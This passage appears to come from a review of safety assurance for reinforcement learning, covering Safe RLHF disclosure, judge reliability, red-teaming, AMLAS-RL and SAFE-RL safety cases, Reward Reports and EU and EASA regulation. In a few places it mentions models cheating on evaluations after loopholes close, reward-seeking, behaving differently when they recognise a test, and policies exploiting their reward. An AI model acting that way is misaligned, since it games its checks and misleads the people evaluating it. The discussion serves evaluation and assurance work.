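In Safe RLHF the specification is a network trained on annotators' opinions, so outsiders need to examine that network as well as the policy. Dai and colleagues released their data and training code. A full disclosure would also include the annotators' instructions and individual disagreements, the reward and cost models, the multiplier's values throughout training, and checkpoints that outsiders could test for reward-seeking. For claims about cheating, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect its tests, and whether it still cheated after researchers closed the loophole.

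People who did not label the training data should judge a fresh set of answers. A random sample alone can be too easy. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a human agreed with an automated judge on 93 of 100 randomly chosen answers, but on only 15 of 25 chosen as likely to be difficult. The judge reported high confidence every time, so its confidence scores were no help in finding the mistakes. For Safe RLHF, a useful sample would include answers with a high reward and a cost just below 0, where an error in the cost model matters most.

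Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, can find failures that neither sample contains, but it cannot give a reliable failure rate for ordinary use. The AI company Anthropic warns that its audits searched for interesting failures, often with details tailored to particular models, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety if the attackers used the same methods as the people who supplied the training prompts.

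Formal verification cannot yet handle language models like these. Leading verifiers still fail on many problems with transformers of 76,000 parameters, and Alpaca-7B has about 90,000 times as many. The main obstacle, however, is that nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmless". Without one, even a faster verifier could at best prove that the cost model's score stays below 0 for a stated set of prompts, and that proof would still cover harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores below 0. Certificates and shields face a similar difficulty, because they would need a model of what people might do with an answer.

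Developers can still prove narrower properties of the software around a language model. For example, if the model can make payments, a separate program can block any payment above a fixed amount, and a verifier can check that program without analysing the model.

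## AMLAS-RL and SAFE-RL: assembling the evidence into a safety case

A benchmark score, a proof about a network and a record of incident-free test flights each support a different claim. Whoever approves a system needs to know how these claims fit together and what is still missing. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

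The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is safe enough to deliver goods in this warehouse". Narrower claims support it, and test results, proofs or expert reviews support those claims. The argument also states its assumptions, so readers can see which claims would fail if, for example, the floor were wet. A proof like the one for ACAS Xu's φ3 could support one narrow claim, but the safety case would still need separate evidence linking the forbidden action to collisions.

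### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which divides work on the machine learning part of a safety case into six stages and supplies template arguments that a team fills in with its own claims and evidence. They wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed collection of examples with known answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to RL, under the name AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

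| Stage | Work in AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements on the model | Requirements concern whole runs, so they may need little translation |
| 3. Data | Collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Write plans for training, internal tests and verification |
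| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Record the reward function, and the cost function if there is one |
| 5. Verification | Test or prove each requirement independently | Look for situations in which the policy exploits its reward |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the complete system | Log sequences of states instead of single errors |

Stage 2 matters because people usually state safety requirements in terms they can't measure on a network. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the network that draws boxes around pedestrians, this becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. Experts then review whether obeying the rule would make the car behave as intended, or the team tests this in simulation.

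The people who verify the model must work independently of those who built it. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who see the verification data are likely to fix the particular cases in it instead of the general weakness.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system. Other components can reduce what the team has to show about the learned policy, for example if a conventional program independently prevents collisions.

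### A delivery vehicle that fails verification

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium. The vehicle has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle before it uses up its 250 units of energy, at one unit per step.

In stage 1, the team requires the vehicle to reach the goal in time on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The team limits collisions because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts workers at risk.

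These requirements pass through stage 2 unchanged because the policy controls the whole vehicle. If it controlled only the steering, the team would have to work out how well it must steer, given how the vehicle brakes. The team still flags the limits on zones and collisions for the RL engineers, since both can conflict with reaching the goal.

In stage 3, the team plans how the vehicle will gather experience. The simulator places all objects at random in each training episode. To encourage exploration, an episode can last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply allows. The developers plan 1,000 test missions. A separate team, whose plan the developers do not see, adds 500 random missions and 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

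In stage 4, the developers train a policy with deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard RL algorithm for continuous actions. The policy turns 48 sensor readings into two wheel speeds. It earns reward for moving closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

The table gives the developers' results and those from stage 5. The verification team produced the last column by running the model checker PRISM on a simplified vehicle model built from another 5,000 missions.

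| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when the vehicle starts near the obstacle. They advise returning to stage 3, so the vehicle never reaches stage 6. In that stage, the team would have tested the complete delivery system, logged the sequence of states around each fault, and looked for odd behaviour that the reward allows, such as always driving in reverse, which could damage some goods.

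### Weak evidence in a well-formed argument

Every result in the table has a place in the argument, but some are weak evidence. The developers' success rate of 60.2% is barely above the required 60%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%. If the true rate were 60.4%, confirming with 95% confidence that it is above 60% would take about 40,000 missions. The 57.6% near the obstacle comes from only 250 missions, so it doesn't establish a failure either.

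The unsuccessful missions are more informative than the margin. In the developers' tests, about 32% of missions ended without success or a collision, presumably because the vehicle ran out of energy. But successful missions used an average of 89 of the 250 units of energy. The vehicle may therefore be getting stuck, and it would make sense to investigate that before running 40,000 more missions.

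The model check provides less independent evidence than it may seem. PRISM calculates exact results for the model, but the probabilities in the model are estimates from simulated missions. The model's states record energy and the distances to the obstacle and unsafe zones, but not speed or direction. A vehicle heading straight for the obstacle and one driving away from it can therefore count as the same state.

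The published formulas also contain mistakes. The PRISM properties swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward collisions. The results suggest that the programs used the intended formulas, but a reader would have to check the code to be sure. The reported collision rate of 7.56% would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions, so either the number of missions was different or the figure is wrong.

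### From damaged goods to a claim

The limit on unsafe zones is the clearest example of how a claim can lose its support between one stage and the next. The steps are:

1. Long exposure in the zones could damage the goods. The team finds this hazard with a HAZOP, a structured review of how an operation could deviate from its design, and puts the danger at a total of around 20 steps.
2. The system requirement is that the vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in the zones.
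3. The requirement on the policy is the same.
4. In testing, the team compares the average number of steps per mission with 20.
5. The safety case would then claim that the policy meets the requirement.

An average cannot support this claim, because the requirement applies to every mission. With an average of 15.51, up to 74% of missions could exceed 20 steps. The training penalty has no threshold at 20 either, so it is the same for the 21st step as for the first. Replacing the penalty with a CMDP and a cost limit of 20 would not help, because that also limits the average. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle is more conclusive, because it means that some missions broke the limit.

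The team could repair the argument by counting the missions that exceed 20 steps. The argument would also have to allow a small probability of failure, because even 500 missions within the limit would show only that fewer than about 0.6% exceed it, at 95% confidence. For the model check, the team could add to each state a running count of steps in the zones, and PRISM could then calculate the probability of exceeding 20 steps.

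The revised claim might be that the vehicle takes more than 20 steps on fewer than 1% of simulated missions with randomly placed objects. This is narrower than the original requirement, and someone who knows the goods would have to decide whether it is acceptable.

### How the reward function shapes the data

Reinforcement learning changes stage 3 the most. In supervised learning, a team can check before training whether the dataset is accurate, matches the intended setting, covers the full range of conditions and includes each condition in a suitable proportion. An RL program creates its data as it acts, so Imrie and colleagues apply these checks to the simulator and the training plan instead.

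The simulator and the plan determine which situations the vehicle could experience, but its actual experience also depends on its policy, and therefore on the reward function, which the team doesn't design until stage 4. For example, a large collision penalty could teach the vehicle early on to stay well away from obstacles. It would then get little practice at manoeuvring beside them, even though the simulator places objects evenly, and might be unprepared for a mission that starts close to an obstacle.

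Imrie and colleagues recognise this overlap between the two stages and leave it to future work. Their results don't show whether it caused the vehicle's trouble near the obstacle. A team could find out by recording how often the agent visits such states during training and comparing policies trained with different penalties.

They also treat Safety-Gymnasium as a perfect copy of the vehicle and its surroundings, which is reasonable only in an example. They plan to repeat the process with a physical robot trained in simulation. The argument will then need evidence about the gap between the simulation and the real world, such as the incursions Tan and colleagues measured with their quadrotor.

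### SAFE-RL's questions

People arguing that a system is safe may pay most attention to evidence that supports their view. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to reduce this bias with SAFE-RL, a framework in which developers answer questions instead of affirming claims. Its 17 questions fall under three goals: readiness for the real world (six questions), risk management (six) and human control (five). Developers must back each answer with evidence, which they either choose from a list or describe in their own words.

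The questions are also labelled by the qualities they examine: ten for safety, seven for robustness, six for generalisation to new situations and four for transparency. These add up to 27 because a question can have several labels. Dearstyne and colleagues use "transparency" broadly, to include interpretability and ease of auditing.

One part of the framework covers whether people can take control when necessary. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a mechanism for this mandatory in every real-world use of RL, though they don't think it makes a system safe on its own.

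Two co-authors and one outside RL expert tried the questions on their own projects. The co-authors worked on small drones, one on keeping them apart and the other on battery use and routes. The outside expert worked on small ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect unfamiliar states or hostile situations.

The first co-author proposed measuring the Mahalanobis distance between each observation and the training data. For a single variable, this is the number of standard deviations between the observation and the training average. If drones were on average 10 metres apart in training, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a gap of 18 metres would score 4. With several variables, the measure also accounts for how they vary together, so it can flag an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

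The second co-author had no complete answer but wrote that problems would be detectable if the drone already had some kind of anomaly detection. The outside expert described an algorithm that detects an adversary, but it may not recognise other unfamiliar states.

The incomplete answer is arguably the most useful of the three, because it shows what work remains. A "yes" can also be weak evidence. The first co-author named a method but did not say how often it misses unfamiliar states or raises false alarms. The published table has a tick beside all three answers, so anyone who only counted ticks would miss the incomplete one.

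All three participants had helped to revise the questions, so the trial gives little indication of how well a team new to SAFE-RL would understand them.

### Reward Reports and later changes

A safety case can go out of date as soon as developers retrain the policy or change its reward. Gilbert and colleagues addressed this problem in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and how they judge its effects. The designers update it after deployment as they change the system or discover that an assumption was wrong.

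For the delivery vehicle, a first version might record that the team set a penalty of 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone and expected average exposure to stay below 20 steps. A later entry could say that vehicles starting near the obstacle averaged 23.48 steps, that the team doubled the penalty in response, and that more vehicles then ran out of energy. An outsider with only the latest code would see a penalty of 0.2, but not the failure that prompted it or its side effect.

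Developers write these reports themselves and may leave out embarrassing results. Outsiders therefore still need the code and logs to check them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't explicitly require a safety case, but a team that has followed AMLAS-RL would already have much of the material it does require. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that simplified documentation and quality management, previously reserved for small and medium-sized companies, are now open to some companies with fewer than 750 employees.

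The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport and in products such as surgical robots among high-risk uses. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows what counts as a safety function. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't qualify. A learned filter that stops a vehicle from hitting people would clearly have a safety function. The vehicle's navigation policy is harder to classify, because avoiding obstacles is part of reaching the goal.

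The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as critical infrastructure;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

These dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. A high-risk system already on the market by the date that applies to it generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining a policy might count as such a change, which is another reason to keep a record of every update.

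### EASA and reinforcement learning

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation. EASA presents them as a response to the AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

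EASA's draft guidance goes further than these specifications. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It invited comments until 12 August. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September EASA was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

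In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that regulators can ask developers, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will notice declining performance. The second question calls for tests like the vehicle's missions near the obstacle. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a developer who relies on human oversight has to show that the person's role is realistic.

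### Testing the frameworks themselves

There is no evidence yet that AMLAS-RL or SAFE-RL makes systems safer. Imrie and colleagues worked through one simulated example of their own, and Dearstyne and colleagues collected answers from three people. Neither group compared its framework with another way of working or followed a system into use. Imrie and colleagues cite a 2024 safety case for the RL component of a small physical car, but its developers used only three of the AMLAS stages, and only after the component existed.

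The vehicle example gives some support to independent verification. The developers' own tests found no problem, but the other team's targeted missions revealed the vehicle's long exposure near the obstacle. However, a developer could adopt independent verification without the rest of AMLAS-RL. Independence also becomes harder to maintain after a failure. Once the developers know that the verifiers start some missions near the obstacle, they may fix only that case, so the verifiers need new tests for the next round.

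Researchers could test the frameworks directly by giving several teams the same policy and documents, with known faults planted in them. Some teams would use AMLAS-RL or SAFE-RL and others their usual review methods. The researchers would compare how many faults each group found, how long the reviews took and how often each group approved an unsafe policy. Imrie and colleagues' example suggests realistic faults to plant, such as swapped labels in a formula, a success rate too close to its threshold, and an average offered as proof that every mission stays within a limit.
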